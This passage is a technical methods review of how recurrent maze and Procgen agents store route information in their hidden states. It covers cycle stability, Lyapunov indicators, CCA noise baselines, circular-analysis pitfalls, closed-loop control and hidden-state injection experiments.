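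The formula also describes a network that changes continuously, but the agent's network updates in steps. For h(t+1) = tanh(−1.5h(t)), the continuous version has an eigenvalue of −2.5 at zero, so it passes the check. In the actual network, each step multiplies a small disturbance from zero by about −1.5, so the disturbance grows and changes sign at every step.

Finally, the updates can shrink disturbances when each is repeated alone and still amplify them in combination. Take two linear updates with the matrices

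A = [0.5, 2; 0, 0.5] and B = [0.5, 0; 2, 0.5]

where the semicolon separates the rows. All their eigenvalues are 0.5. Yet applying one after the other multiplies some disturbances by about 4.5, because each matrix amplifies the direction that the other one feeds.

A better check uses the full GRU equations. The analyst computes the Jacobian J(t) at each step of the cycle with the observation the agent received there, then multiplies the matrices in order:

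M = J(T) … J(2) J(1)

If every eigenvalue of M has a magnitude below 1, small disturbances die out over successive laps. The largest magnitude, μ, gives the long-run exponential rate per step at which disturbances grow or shrink, ln(μ)/T. This result applies only to one orbit and its immediate surroundings, so the network may have many other stable orbits elsewhere.

Bonassi and colleagues give a limit on the size of a GRU's weights that guarantees the network forgets its starting state, for the whole range of hidden states and all inputs between −1 and 1. Among other things, the absolute weights in each row of the matrix that computes the proposed values from the old hidden state must add up to less than 2. Many networks that forget their starting state don't meet this condition. By default, PyTorch draws the weights of a GRU with N units uniformly from between −1/√N and 1/√N. With 128 units,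 the absolute weights in a typical row add up to about 5.7, far above the limit, although such a network probably forgets its starting state within a few steps.

### How fast disturbances fade

Both maze papers also measured stability directly. The follow-up runs two copies of the system, one of them with a tiny disturbance, and tracks the distance δ between them. Its finite-time Lyapunov indicator over K steps is

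λ(t, K) = 1/(K − 1) × Σ ln[δ(t+k+1) / δ(t+k)], summed from k = 0 to K − 1

A negative value means that the two copies approach each other, and a positive one that they separate. (Here λ is a logarithmic rate, unlike the factor λ in the theorem.) Neighbouring terms in the sum cancel, which leaves

λ(t, K) = ln[δ(t+K) / δ(t)] / (K − 1)

so only the first and last distances matter.

Li and Liu give two very different sets of values. Their text says that mature, stable cycles often have exponents of about −0.1 to −0.4. In their histogram for the trained GRU, however, the peak is at about −0.004, compared with +0.028 for a random GRU. Read as rates per step, these numbers describe very different networks:

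| Exponent per step | Time to halve or double | Left after an 18-step lap | Left after 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | halves in 1.7 steps | 0.07% | practically nothing |
| −0.1 | halves in 6.9 steps | 17% | practically nothing |
| −0.004 | halves in 173 steps | 93% | 1.8% |
| +0.028 | doubles in 25 steps | 166% | not possible |

At −0.004 per step, a disturbance takes almost ten laps to halve. The values in the text might be rates per lap, since −0.004 per step over a 25-step lap gives −0.1. The histogram shows measured values, while the text gives its range only as an example.

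The slow rate also fits poorly with the replay results. A random start with 128 activations lies about 11 units from the origin. If its distance from the cycle were also about 11 and shrank at a rate of 0.004 per step, about 0.2 would remain after 1,000 steps, and the closure error over an 18-step lap would be about 0.014, more than a thousand times the reported 10⁻⁵. To reach the reported error in 1,000 steps, the distance would have to shrink about three times as fast. The two papers may have used different networks, or the 2025 measurements may have included disturbances that changed the agent's moves.

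Slow decay may help the network retain information. With an exponent of −0.004, a disturbance shrinks to 37% of its original size in 250 steps, which is about as long as the agent typically searches. A network with an exponent of −0.4 would lose nearly everything it had stored within a single lap, unless the information was encoded by which of several stable orbits the network followed.

The bottom row of the table shows why a finite-time exponent should be reported with its time window. Each GRU activation stays between −1 and 1, so two hidden states with 128 activations can be at most 2√128, or about 22.6, apart. Li and Liu used a disturbance of 0.01, which can grow by a factor of at most 2,263. At +0.028 per step, it would reach that limit after 276 steps, so the exponent must come from a shorter window or from a method that repeatedly resets the disturbance to a small size.

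The follow-up used a window of 1,000 steps, which limits how high or low its scores can be. With the same initial disturbance of 0.01, no GRU of this size could score above +0.008. In 32-bit arithmetic, two activations of ordinary size become identical once they differ by less than about 10⁻⁷, so the score could hardly fall below about −0.012. The signs of the scores are informative, but their sizes depend on the window and the initial disturbance.

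The indicator can also be positive when the agent has returned to the same cycle. Suppose a disturbance makes the agent bump into a wall once before it resumes its usual route. It then stays one step behind the undisturbed copy, so the distance between the copies remains large. Measuring the distance from the disturbed state to the nearest point on the cycle, rather than to the other copy, solves this problem.

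### Results from other tasks and networks

The follow-up uses games from Procgen, a collection in which each level has its own procedurally generated layout and the agent sees a 64-by-64-pixel colour image. Li and colleagues trained agents with evolution strategies and with PPO, and compared simple recurrent networks, GRUs and Mamba, a newer design that updates its memory with a simpler, linear rule. The hidden state carried over when the agent replayed a level, as it did in the maze.

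They show closed loops from eight Procgen games, with three example levels for each combination of game, architecture and training method. The evidence that these loops are stable is narrower, because they report the stability indicator for only three combinations: a GRU trained with evolution strategies in mazes, a GRU trained with PPO in the game Jumper, and Mamba trained with PPO in Jumper. In all three, the indicator was consistently negative for trained networks and positive for random networks.

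The researchers also added random noise to the hidden state at one step, after the run had settled into a loop. In the mazes and most of the games, the hidden state soon returned to its loop, but recovery took much longer in two games with many moving objects. They plotted these runs on principal components fitted to the undisturbed run, which can hide part of a disturbance. They say the observations were otherwise unchanged. If so, the test shows that the network recovers from a disturbance when its inputs are fixed. A running agent might not recover as well, because the noise could change its moves and therefore what it observes.

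### Random networks as a baseline

Li and colleagues found closed loops only in trained networks, and argue from this that the loops are learned. Fioratti, Marcaccioli and Casola (2026) show in *A Random-Matrix Criterion for Initializing Gated Recurrent Neural Networks* that whether a random network forms loops depends largely on the size of its weights. They draw each recurrent weight from a normal distribution with variance g²/N, where N is the number of units and g is the gain. Without inputs or biases, a random GRU settles to zero if g is below 2 and becomes chaotic if it is above 2.

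The threshold follows from a short calculation. When the hidden state is zero, every gate is half open, so one step multiplies a small disturbance by the matrix

J = ½I + (g/4)U

where I leaves the disturbance unchanged and U is a random matrix. In a large network, the eigenvalues of U fill a disc of radius 1 around zero. The largest eigenvalue of J is therefore about ½ + g/4, which reaches 1 when g = 2. *Gating creates slow modes and controls phase-space complexity in GRUs and LSTMs* (2020) likewise finds that the zero state becomes unstable when the largest magnitude among the eigenvalues passes 1.

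PyTorch's default weights correspond to a gain of about 0.58, which makes the largest eigenvalue about 0.64. Disturbances then halve in less than two steps, at an exponent of about −0.44. A random GRU with these weights would be far more stable than the trained network in the 2025 histogram. Random biases on the gates do not change this conclusion, because they can lower the critical gain only to about 1.4. Inputs probably strengthen the conclusion. In forecasting tests with the LSTM, another gated design, the best gain was slightly above the predicted threshold, which Fioratti and colleagues attribute to the external input, since it tends to suppress chaos.

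Replaying observations to such a network should produce a single, cleanly closed loop. The positive exponents in the maze papers may therefore reflect large random weights, but they could also come from the environment. Results on Mamba make the second explanation more plausible. Halloran, Gulati and Roysdon (2024) proved in *Mamba State-Space Models Are Lyapunov-Stable Learners* that the largest Lyapunov exponent of a Mamba block is never positive, whatever its weights, so if two copies receive the same inputs, the distance between their memories cannot keep growing exponentially. Yet the random Mamba network in Jumper had positive exponents. The most likely cause is that the disturbance changed one of the agent's actions, which changed the screen and so all later inputs. In that case, the exponents describe the game and the agent together and are weak evidence of chaos in the network.

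The action-consistency filter doesn't make the comparison fair either. A random network will almost certainly fail it on a trained agent's route, since it never learned those moves, but it can pass on a recording of its own behaviour. For example, when an agent with a random, contractive network walks into a wall, the observation stays the same, so the hidden state approaches a fixed point. If the most likely action there is still a move into the wall, the agent stays where it is forever. This is a stable cycle with a period of one step, and it passes the filter. A random network is unlikely, however, to produce a cycle that passes through the goal.

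A fairer baseline would include random networks at several gains, including the software's default. It would also include copies of the trained network with the weights shuffled within each matrix, which keeps their values but destroys the arrangement produced by training. The analyst should replay the same observations to all of these networks and report the number of distinct orbits, the share that close, and the rate per lap from the matrix M. Separately, the analyst should run each network in the maze by itself and count how many of its cycles include the goal.

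## Whether sampled cycles mirror behaviour

An analyst can collect thousands of stable cycles by replaying observations, and knows the route for each one. Li and Liu and the 2026 follow-up used such collections to test whether similar routes have similar cycles. Routes differ in length, and a cycle has one hidden state for each step of its route, so neither routes nor cycles can be compared directly with one another. Both studies therefore turned each route into a fixed-size image, and the follow-up also reduced each cycle to a single point.

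### Turning a route into an image

The image has 21 by 21 pixels, or 441 numbers. For a route through L points, the brightness of a pixel is

brightness = max over i of max(0, α − β × d(i))

where d(i) is the distance from the pixel to the i-th point of the route. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, a pixel on the route has a brightness of 1, a pixel two units away has 0.5, and a pixel four or more units away is black. Only the nearest point of the route counts, so a cell doesn't get brighter if the agent crosses it five times. The difference between two routes is the Euclidean distance between their images.

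Li and colleagues checked this measure on a few drawn paths. One path was 4.38 from a nearby path and 7.35 from a more distant one. A small detour changed the image by 2.32 and a large one by 4.67. They say the measure approximates the work needed to move one path onto the other, but this holds only at short range. Once the bright areas of two paths no longer overlap, moving the paths further apart does not change the distance between their images.

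The image also discards the order of the points. If it shows the whole maze, a route and its reverse look identical, even if one leads up and the other down. If the image always puts the start of the route in the centre, a route and its reverse look different, but routes of the same shape in different parts of the maze look identical. The follow-up describes the image as covering the maze area, but Li and Liu's results fit a central start better, since their images separated "up" from "down". The choice determines what a match with the hidden states can mean, so anyone repeating the analysis should state which version they use.

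### Turning a cycle into a point

The follow-up represents each cycle by its centroid, the average of its hidden states:

centroid = (h(1) + h(2) + … + h(T)) / T

The centroid contains no information about the cycle's size, shape or direction. The one-unit cycle that alternates between 2/3 and 4/3 has a centroid of 1, and so does a unit that stays at 1. A match between centroids and images is therefore evidence about the average hidden state on a route, whether or not the states form a loop. A centroid also has no phase, although one caption in the follow-up says that the matched points also show the agent's phase within the cycle.

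Li and Liu are less clear about what one sample is. In their plots of principal components, each point is a single time step. If their correlation analysis also treated each time step as a sample, it paired every step of a route with the same image.

### The reported correlations

CCA pairs a weighted sum of hidden-state dimensions with a weighted sum of pixels, and each pair is called a mode. Li and Liu report correlations of 0.8 to 0.9 or more in the first five to ten modes. Li and colleagues report correlations above 0.7 in all ten leading modes, using 20,000 cycles for each combination of task, network and training method. They also redrew the images of the maze routes with four radii and three definitions of distance. The leading correlations stayed above 0.85 in all twelve versions, so the result doesn't depend on how quickly the brightness fades.

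CCA ignores scale. A blend that accounts for a thousandth of the variation in the hidden states can still have a correlation of 0.99, so high correlations don't prove that the two sets have the same overall layout. Li and colleagues therefore also measured the distance between every two centroids and between the corresponding images, and correlated the two lists of distances:

| Agent | Correlation of distances | Variance left unexplained |
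|---|---|---|
| Mamba trained with PPO, mazes | 0.95 | 9% |
| Mamba trained with PPO, Jumper | 0.85 | 28% |
| GRU trained with PPO, Jumper | 0.75 | 44% |

They call the relation between the two sets isometric, which would mean distances are preserved. The first row comes close, but the last is a much looser match. The table doesn't include the GRU trained with an evolution strategy, the maze agent they used for most of their other tests. The number of distances also makes the evidence look stronger than it is. A set of 20,000 cycles has almost 200 million pairs, but each cycle appears in 19,999 of them. A significance test should therefore shuffle whole cycles rather than individual distances.

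### A control made of random states

A trained agent's hidden states have to produce the right moves, and this requirement alone could link them to the route. To test how much of the link it explains, Li and colleagues built 10,000 artificial cycles. For each step of a real route, they drew a random hidden state and adjusted it until the output layer chose the recorded action. The correlations between these cycles and the images fell sharply after the third mode, while the trained maze agent's correlations stayed above 0.7 for more than ten modes.

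Li and colleagues suggest that the three modes reflect what is needed to code position and action. There is a simpler explanation. Each artificial state depends only on the action at that step, so the centroid is approximately

centroid ≈ p(up) m(up) + p(down) m(down) + p(left) m(left) + p(right) m(right)

where p is the share of steps with a given move and m is the average state that the procedure creates for that move. The four shares add up to 1, so only three of them can vary freely. The control therefore can't produce more than three modes above the level of noise. In a game with more actions, it could produce more.

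This control shows that the mix of moves on a route cannot account for ten modes. However, the artificial states receive no observations and are not connected from one step to the next, so the control cannot show how much of the match comes from the observations.

### How much correlation comes from noise

CCA searches through many possible blends and keeps the best, so it finds correlations even between unrelated datasets. Bykhovskaya and Gorin (2024), in *Canonical Correlation Analysis*, review the theory for two large, independent sets of normally distributed data. If n is the number of samples, and c₁ and c₂ are the two numbers of dimensions divided by n, the leading correlation is close to

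r = √(c₁(1 − c₂)) + √(c₂(1 − c₁))

They give the square of this quantity, the upper edge of the range of squared correlations that noise produces. Yang (2020), in *Sample canonical correlation coefficients of high-dimensional random vectors*, proved that the result also holds for non-normal data if extreme values are rare enough.

Li and Liu give the size of their datasets as 4,000 samples with 128 hidden-state dimensions and 441 pixels. This makes c₁ = 441/4,000 = 0.110 and c₂ = 128/4,000 = 0.032, so

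r = √(0.110 × 0.968) + √(0.032 × 0.890) = 0.327 + 0.169 ≈ 0.50

In theory, pure noise would therefore give a leading correlation of about 0.5 and a tenth correlation of about 0.45, so a slow decline across ten modes is not evidence of a shared structure. The level of the correlations matters instead, and 0.8 to 0.9 is far above this noise baseline.

| Samples | Hidden-state dimensions | Image dimensions | Leading correlation from noise |
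|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 128 | 441 | 0.89 |
| 4,000 | 128 | 441 | 0.50 |
| 20,000 | 128 | 441 | 0.23 |
| 4,000 | 40 | 40 | 0.20 |
| 4,000 | 10 | 10 | 0.10 |

The first row shows that repeated samples can produce a high correlation from noise alone. If 4,000 samples consisted of 1,000 different ones copied four times, the correlation would be 0.89, about as high as the reported values. Replay can easily create near-copies, because many random starts end on the same orbit. This is less of a concern in the follow-up, which took its 20,000 cycles from distinct task instances. Li and Liu don't say how many different routes their 4,000 samples came from.

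The number of dimensions is also uncertain. Li and Liu write in their results that they did not reduce either dataset before CCA. In a methods caption, they write that they first applied PCA to reduce the dimensionality, but they give the sizes after PCA as 128 and 441, the same as before. If PCA kept every component, it only rotated the data. Rotation doesn't affect CCA, so the chance level remains 0.5.

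Their random-network baseline suggests that they did reduce the data. The text reports correlations of only 0.1 to 0.2 for random networks, which is well below what noise should give at full dimensionality but would fit datasets that PCA had cut to between 10 and 40 dimensions each. However, their plot for a random network shows strong correlations in the first few modes, so the figures in the text may refer only to later modes. The follow-up clearly applies PCA first but doesn't state how many components it kept.

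Noise also inflates correlations that are real. For a single true correlation ρ, Bykhovskaya and Gorin give the squared correlation that an analyst would observe, which can be written as

observed² = (ρ²(1 − c₁) + c₁)(ρ²(1 − c₂) + c₂) / ρ²

With 4,000 samples at full size, a true correlation of 0.76 would appear as 0.80, and one of 0.88 as 0.90. A true correlation below about 0.25 would be undetectable, because the leading observed correlation would be 0.5 with or without it.

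The usual safeguard is to choose the blends on one part of the data and measure their correlation on another. Neither maze paper reports such a test. Li and Liu's section on cross-validation instead describes repeating the whole analysis with other mazes, stages of training and replay conditions. Each repetition chooses new blends to fit its own data, so its correlations are inflated in the same way.

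In psychiatry, a much stronger result failed a test on new data. *Evaluating the evidence for biotypes of depression* repeated an earlier study's comparison of brain connectivity and symptoms and found leading correlations of 0.99 and 0.98, which fell to about zero on held-out data. The original study had only about 1.3 subjects per variable, and both studies had used the same data to select the connections that correlated best with symptoms and to measure the correlations.

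Li and Liu's dataset has about seven samples per dimension. *Multivariate brain-behaviour associations in psychiatric disorders* cites guidelines that recommend at least 10, and stricter ones that recommend 42 or 50. Helmer, Warrington and colleagues (2024), in *On the stability of canonical correlation analysis and partial least squares*, found in simulations that fewer samples are enough when the true correlation is high, so seven may be adequate here. They also found that held-out correlations underestimate the true value by about as much as in-sample ones overestimate it, so an analyst should report both. As with probes, the held-out data should consist of whole mazes and shouldn't repeat routes from the data used for fitting.

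### Rings without a code for direction

Li and Liu coloured the rings in their principal component plots by direction of travel, and each direction often occupied its own arc. They took this as a preliminary sign that the network encodes direction and distance.

A closed orbit looks like a ring in any projection that preserves its shape, whatever its states encode. Take a network whose hidden state only counts the steps of an 18-step lap, like the hand of a clock:

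h(t) = (cos(2πt/18), sin(2πt/18))

If the agent moves right nine times and then down nine times, colouring the ring by direction divides it into two clean halves, although the state contains only the step number. The distance to the goal also changes smoothly around the ring.

Recording states on a different route distinguishes the two explanations. If the agent alternates between moving right and down, a step counter produces a ring whose colours alternate, while a code for direction still groups all moves to the right together. Another test is to train a probe to predict direction on some routes and evaluate it on others where the same step numbers go with different moves.

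The path images also form a ring, but they contain no information from the network. Their ring shows only that the routes differ mainly in direction, and any agent that walked the same routes would produce it.

### Untrained networks as the missing control

Replayed observations already carry information about the route. On a horizontal stretch, the cells to the left and right of the agent are nearly always open, and along the top edge of the maze, the upper row of the patch is always blocked. A network that only responds to its input will therefore have different centroids for different routes.

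For a simple contractive network, the connection is exact. Suppose that

h(t+1) = λh(t) + W o(t)

where λ is between 0 and 1 and W is a matrix of random weights. On a repeating cycle, the average of h(t+1) equals the average of h(t), so averaging both sides gives

centroid = W × (average observation) / (1 − λ)

The centroid is the average 3 by 3 patch, mixed by random weights. The central cell is always open, so up to eight numbers vary between routes. Even without training, this network could therefore produce eight modes, compared with three for the random states in Li and colleagues' control. The size of the correlations would depend on how closely the average patch follows the shape of the route, which the analyst would have to measure.

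An untrained GRU could do even better. Successive patches share six of their nine cells, so comparing them often reveals the last move. If the hidden state retains some information about the last two patches, its average could reflect roughly how often the agent moved in each direction, and therefore roughly where the route ended. In the Procgen games, each observation is a colour image of 12,288 numbers, so an untrained network has far more information to pass on.

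The missing control is therefore an untrained contractive network driven by the same observations. A GRU with PyTorch's default weights should be suitable, since disturbances to its state die out within a few steps. The analyst would replay every route to it, compute the centroids and run the same CCA. The untrained network would nearly always fail the action-consistency filter on these routes, so the fair comparison is with the trained network's cycles before filtering. If the untrained network reached correlations of 0.6 in ten modes, the trained network's 0.8 would be much less impressive than it is next to a control whose correlations drop sharply after three modes.

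It is even simpler to leave out the network and correlate the average observations with the images directly. In *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience*, Rubinov (2023) argues that researchers often present existing knowledge as a discovery because they don't test new hypotheses against a benchmark model of what is already known. He estimates that the problem has affected more than three thousand studies in network neuroscience over a decade. For the maze agent, the known fact is that observations depend on the route.

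Reversed routes are a stricter test. A route and its reverse pass through the same patches, so their average observations are nearly the same and the simple network above barely separates them. If the trained network's centroids separate the two much more clearly than an untrained GRU's do, the difference can't come from the average observation.

### Selecting cycles by their behaviour

The action-consistency filter keeps only cycles that reproduce the recorded actions. Together with the starting point, these actions determine the route and hence its image. Li and colleagues therefore reported a correlation with behaviour in cycles they had already selected for agreeing with it.

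Neuroscientists call this kind of problem circular analysis, or double dipping. *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (2009) defines double dipping as using the same data both to select what to analyse and to analyse it. This distorts the results unless the statistic is inherently independent of the selection. In a simulation on the website of MRC CBU, a brain research unit in Cambridge, a brain region responded equally to conditions A and B and not at all to C and D. When the researchers located the region by looking for a difference between A and D, the same data also showed a significant but false difference between A and B. The difference disappeared when they located the region with independent data.

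A small calculation shows how strongly a filter on actions can affect a correlation. Suppose that each cycle is described by one number h, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and that each route leads either left (−1) or right (+1), independently of h. The network goes right if h is positive. Before filtering, h and the route are uncorrelated. The filter keeps the half of the cycles in which the sign of h matches the route, and among these the correlation is

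√(2/π) ≈ 0.80

Testing on held-out cycles doesn't help, because they passed the same filter and also correlate at 0.80. The analyst has to look at the unfiltered cycles.

The filter can reasonably be defended because a cycle that passes corresponds to something the running agent could do, and in a running agent the hidden states do produce the route. The correlation then correctly describes working cycles, but any network that chooses the right moves must show part of it. Li and colleagues' random states measure this guaranteed part, at least for the output layer's direct effect, and it ends after three modes. The random states can't show what else the filter selects in a trained network, where the recurrent weights link the directions that determine the action to all the others.

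The rejected cycles, or ghost orbits, could help show whether sampled cycles mirror behaviour. For each route, the analyst can compute the correlations with the image of the replayed route for the cycles that passed, for the ghost orbits and for both together. If the ghost orbits match the images equally well, the match comes mainly from the observations, because the actions of these orbits are wrong. The analyst should also report how many routes had no passing cycle, since leaving those routes out limits the result to routes that the network can sustain.

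### The missing comparison with ordinary rollouts

Li and Liu say that replayed cycles reflect the agent's strategy better than states recorded during ordinary exploration and are less affected by random behaviour. Neither paper includes the same analysis of ordinary rollouts, so they support this claim only with their three objections to rollouts, not with a measurement.

To measure it, an analyst could take one trained network and one set of mazes and collect four samples:

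- exploratory attempts from ordinary runs
- settled laps from the same runs
- replayed cycles for the same settled routes, before filtering
- the replayed cycles that pass the filter

Each row would pair the average hidden state over one attempt, lap or cycle with the image of its route. All four samples should have the same number of rows and keep the same number of principal components. The analyst would choose the blends using half of the mazes and test them on the other half. As a baseline, the analyst could shuffle the images between mazes, swapping only those whose routes have similar lengths.

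The comparison also needs a definition of "cleaner". The measure could be the correlation on new mazes or the stability of the blends, which Helmer and colleagues measured by how closely the weights from independent samples agree. If replayed cycles yield the same weights from 1,000 rows as settled laps do from 4,000, they are cleaner by this second measure. A third test is to choose the blends on replayed cycles and apply them to ordinary laps, to see whether the findings carry over to the agent's normal behaviour.

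The variety of routes affects the correlations, so it has to be similar in every sample. Because exploratory paths wander more than settled ones, the analyst should select subsets whose images vary by similar amounts. During exploratory attempts, the hidden state may reflect either the path the agent is walking or the route it will eventually adopt, so it makes sense to try images of both.

Collecting the rollouts would take little compute. 4,000 settled laps take about 1.1 million steps, since each maze needs about 250 steps of search and an 18-step lap. The follow-up's replay procedure takes 100 million updates for a single route.

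Settled laps and filtered cycles will probably give similar results, because once a greedy agent has fully settled in an unchanging maze, its lap is already a cycle that passes the filter. Replay may add other orbits for the same route, and it can supply routes that the agent rarely chooses, but it can't make that lap cleaner. Exploratory attempts will probably differ more from the other samples. A lower correlation during exploration wouldn't necessarily be noise, since the agent's memory is still changing while it searches and may hold information about the maze that an image of a single path doesn't contain.

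## Testing sampled states in a running agent

Even a strong correlation between cycles and routes doesn't prove that the network uses the information an analyst finds in its hidden states. The analyst can test this more directly by injection, which means writing a sampled state into an agent, letting it run and checking whether its behaviour changes as predicted. The agent has to be running because a network can behave very differently once its own actions determine what it observes.

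### Open loop and closed loop

Replay tests a network in an open loop, whereas a running agent is in a closed loop with its environment. Ger and Barak (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of RNNs in Closed-Loop Environments*, took two identical networks of 100 units with the same starting weights and trained one in each setting. The task was to push a mass to a target position and hold it there. At each step, the mass moves as follows:

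position(t+1) = position(t) + velocity(t)

velocity(t+1) = velocity(t) + push(t)

Engineers call this system a double integrator because pushes add up to a velocity and velocities add up to a position. The networks observed only the position.

The closed-loop network learned by controlling the mass for 50 steps at a time. The open-loop network learned to copy a teacher, a network that could already do the task, on random inputs. During training, Ger and Barak tested the open-loop network by having it control the mass. Its control improved at first, then became much worse before it recovered. During the recovery, its error in controlling the mass fell about 10,000-fold, but its copying error fell only about tenfold. The copying error was therefore a poor guide to how the network would behave when controlling the mass.

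Two simple controllers show how this can happen. Both choose the push by the rule

push = −k₁ × position − k₂ × velocity

where k₁ and k₂ are fixed numbers called gains. With this rule, one step multiplies the position and velocity by the matrix [1, 1; −k₁, 1 − k₂]. Its eigenvalues are the solutions of

λ² − (2 − k₂)λ + (1 − k₂ + k₁) = 0

With gains of (0.25, 0), the controller ignores velocity. The equation becomes λ² − 2λ + 1.25 = 0, so λ = 1 ± 0.5i. The size of these eigenvalues is √1.25, or about 1.12, so the mass swings about 12% further with every step. With gains of (0.25, 0.5), the equation is λ² − 1.5λ + 0.75 = 0, so λ = 0.75 ± 0.43i. The size is now √0.75, or about 0.87, and the swings die out. If the mass starts at rest one unit from the target, its position changes like this:

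| Step | Gains (0.25, 0) | Gains (0.25, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| 6 | −1.83 | −0.42 |
| 20 | −9.2 | −0.06 |
| 50 | −98 | 0.001 |

After three steps, the controller that eventually fails has brought the mass closer to the target than the one that eventually succeeds. Tests of a running agent should therefore cover the whole episode, not just the first few steps.

To analyse a network in place of these controllers, Ger and Barak combined the mass and a linear network in one joint matrix:

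P = [A, Bzᵀ; mCA, W]

A describes how the mass moves, B how a push affects it, and C which part of the mass's state the network receives as input. W, m and z are the network's recurrent, input and output weights. The joint system is stable only if every eigenvalue of P has magnitude below 1.

The eigenvalues of W alone can be misleading. If W is zero, the network by itself is as stable as possible, because any disturbance to its hidden state disappears after one step. But P then has the eigenvalues 1 ± √(zᵀm). If zᵀm is −0.25, these are 1 ± 0.5i, the same as for the failing controller, and the mass swings further and further from the target.

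A network can also be unstable when its observations are fixed but stable in the closed loop. Suppose a single unit follows h(t+1) = 1.2h(t) − 0.5y(t), and its environment returns the unit's last value as the next observation, so y(t+1) = h(t). If the observations are fixed, a disturbance to the unit grows by 20% per step. In the closed loop, the eigenvalues have a magnitude of √0.5, or about 0.71, and the disturbance dies out, so a replay test would misjudge this network as well as the previous one.

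During closed-loop training, the error stopped falling until the largest eigenvalues of P dropped below 1 in magnitude. By then, the network had learned to infer the velocity, which it couldn't observe.

A greedy maze agent is less sensitive to disturbances, since a tiny one rarely changes its moves. But an injection is usually larger, so the analyst has to measure its effects in the maze.

### Memory outside the network

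An injection changes only the hidden state, but an agent can also store information in its surroundings. *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2020) compares two agents in a T-maze with a wide corridor. A grass or sand tile near the start showed which end held the reward, and the agents could see only one tile in each direction. Only one agent had a recurrent memory, but both chose the correct end in at least about 98% of runs.

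The researchers then pushed each agent to the opposite side of the corridor after three steps. The agent with memory still chose correctly, with an estimated probability of 0.996 for either cue. For the agent without memory, the probability fell to 0.107 after grass and 0.004 after sand. That agent had been using the nearest wall to keep track of the cue, much as Suau and colleagues' agents used their path. Copying its internal state into a fresh agent at the start would transfer nothing.

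In the maze task, this explanation can't account for the short later attempts, because only the hidden state carries over through the reset.

Déletang and colleagues also show why forcing a change can reveal more than watching. In their example, a red agent and a blue agent step left or right at the same moment. One picks its direction at random and the other usually copies it. From recordings alone, each is equally likely to be the leader. But when the researchers forced the red agent to go left and the blue one went right, the probability that blue was the leader rose to 0.82. Similarly, if an activation and a move always occur together, recordings alone can't show whether the activation causes the move. Overwriting the activation is one way to find out.

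### How to inject a hidden state

Li and colleagues give a procedure for the maze agent. With a few details added, it has six steps:

1. Let an agent settle in a maze, and save its hidden state h* just after a reset, when it is back at the start.
2. Convert h* into the coordinates to be tested, such as the CCA directions that matched hidden states with route images.
3. Replace the chosen coordinates with random values and leave the others alone.
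4. Convert the result back into 128 activations.
5. Write these into a fresh agent at the start of the same maze, before its first observation.
6. Run the agent until it has settled or used up a fixed number of steps. Record the length of every attempt, the time it took to settle and whether it reached the goal at all.

The timing in the first step matters because a hidden state corresponds to a particular point on the route. If the analyst saves h* halfway through a lap and injects it at the start, the agent's memory won't match its position. Poor performance might then result from this mismatch rather than from missing information.

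Injecting the complete state mainly tests the code, because a greedy agent will repeat the original agent's moves exactly, whatever the hidden state represents. The informative results come from changing the maze, the agent's position or part of the state.

### Results in the maze

Both maze papers report how long agents took to settle on a route. The figures are the peaks of histograms:

| Hidden state at the start | Typical time to settle |
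|---|---|
| Empty, as in a normal run | about 250 steps |
| Complete settled state | about 50 steps |
| Top CCA directions kept, the rest randomised | about 50 steps |
| Top CCA directions randomised, the rest kept | about 250 steps |

The peaks are the same in both papers, so they may come from a single experiment and shouldn't count as a replication.

A settling time of 50 steps probably means the agent followed a good route almost at once. If the criterion for settling is three identical laps, a route of 18 moves can't meet it in fewer than 54 steps. The criterion therefore sets a minimum settling time, and an analyst should report it with the results. A peak in settling times also doesn't show the runs that took very long or never settled, so the analyst should report the share of failures too.

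In the third row, the agent settled about as fast as with the complete state, even though at least 118 of the 128 directions were random (Li and Liu typically selected the top 5 to 10). Together with the fourth row, this is good evidence that the information behind the head start is concentrated in the top directions.

Li and Liu make a stronger claim in their introduction, that perturbing these directions "doubles path length and halves success". In the abstract, they write only that perturbations sharply degrade navigation. Their results section gives no path lengths or success rates, and describes performance in words such as "collapses". They also report there that injecting random or low-correlation signals brought negligible gains, again without numbers. The settling times are therefore the only quantitative evidence for the effect.

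### Moving a memory into another agent

An earlier experiment moved a whole memory from one agent to another. Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, trained blind agents to reach a given point in 3D replicas of real houses. The agents received the goal's location and their own position and heading, but nothing about walls or furniture. They could move forward 25 centimetres, turn 10 degrees or stop. An agent could detect an obstacle only by noticing that a step forward hadn't moved it as far as usual.

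The blind agents reached the goal 95.1% of the time in houses they had never encountered, mostly by following walls. Agents without memory almost never reached it. The blind agents' path efficiency was 62.9%. This measure divides the length of the shortest path by the length of the agent's path, counts failures as zero and averages over all episodes.

After one agent reached the goal, the researchers copied its final memory into a second agent, the recipient. The recipient started from the same point with the same goal. Its efficiency was 85.0%, slightly above the 83.0% of an agent with a depth camera. Recipients did equally well when they had to travel from the goal back to the start, so the memory was more than a list of moves in the original order.

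As controls, Wijmans and colleagues started some recipients with an empty memory and gave others the memory of an untrained network that the researchers had moved along the explorer's path. Recipients with the untrained network's memory did no better than those with an empty one, and recipients with the trained network's memory did 13 percentage points better than both.

These controls also show that the memory accounts for only part of the recipient's advantage. The recipient was 22 points more efficient than the explorer, but a recipient with an empty memory would still have been about 9 points more efficient. Roughly 3 of those 9 points come from leaving out the 5% of episodes in which the explorer failed. The rest may come from other differences between the tasks, such as the recipient's starting direction, which was the explorer's final heading.

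The recipient in this experiment had the same design as the explorer but its own weights, and the researchers trained it separately to use the explorer's memories. Its success shows that the memory contained useful information about the house, but not that the explorer used this information, because the recipient may have learned to extract something the explorer ignored. The recipient is therefore like a probe that outputs a path. In the maze injections, by contrast, the network that reads the injected state has the same weights as the network that wrote it.

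In another version, the researchers removed the position and heading readings, so a recipient had only the explorer's memory and its own last action. Recipients trained for this task often completed trips of up to 5 metres.

### Shortcuts and forgotten detours

The recipients saved distance by leaving out the explorers' detours. Wijmans and colleagues labelled 216 episodes by hand and counted any stretch of path that roughly formed a loop as a detour. They found at least one in 62% of the episodes, and the average detour took 101 steps and covered 8.2 metres.

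To measure how much of this the recipients left out, they calculated two averages:

- the distance from each point on the explorer's path to the nearest point on the recipient's path
- the distance from each point on the recipient's path to the nearest point on the explorer's path

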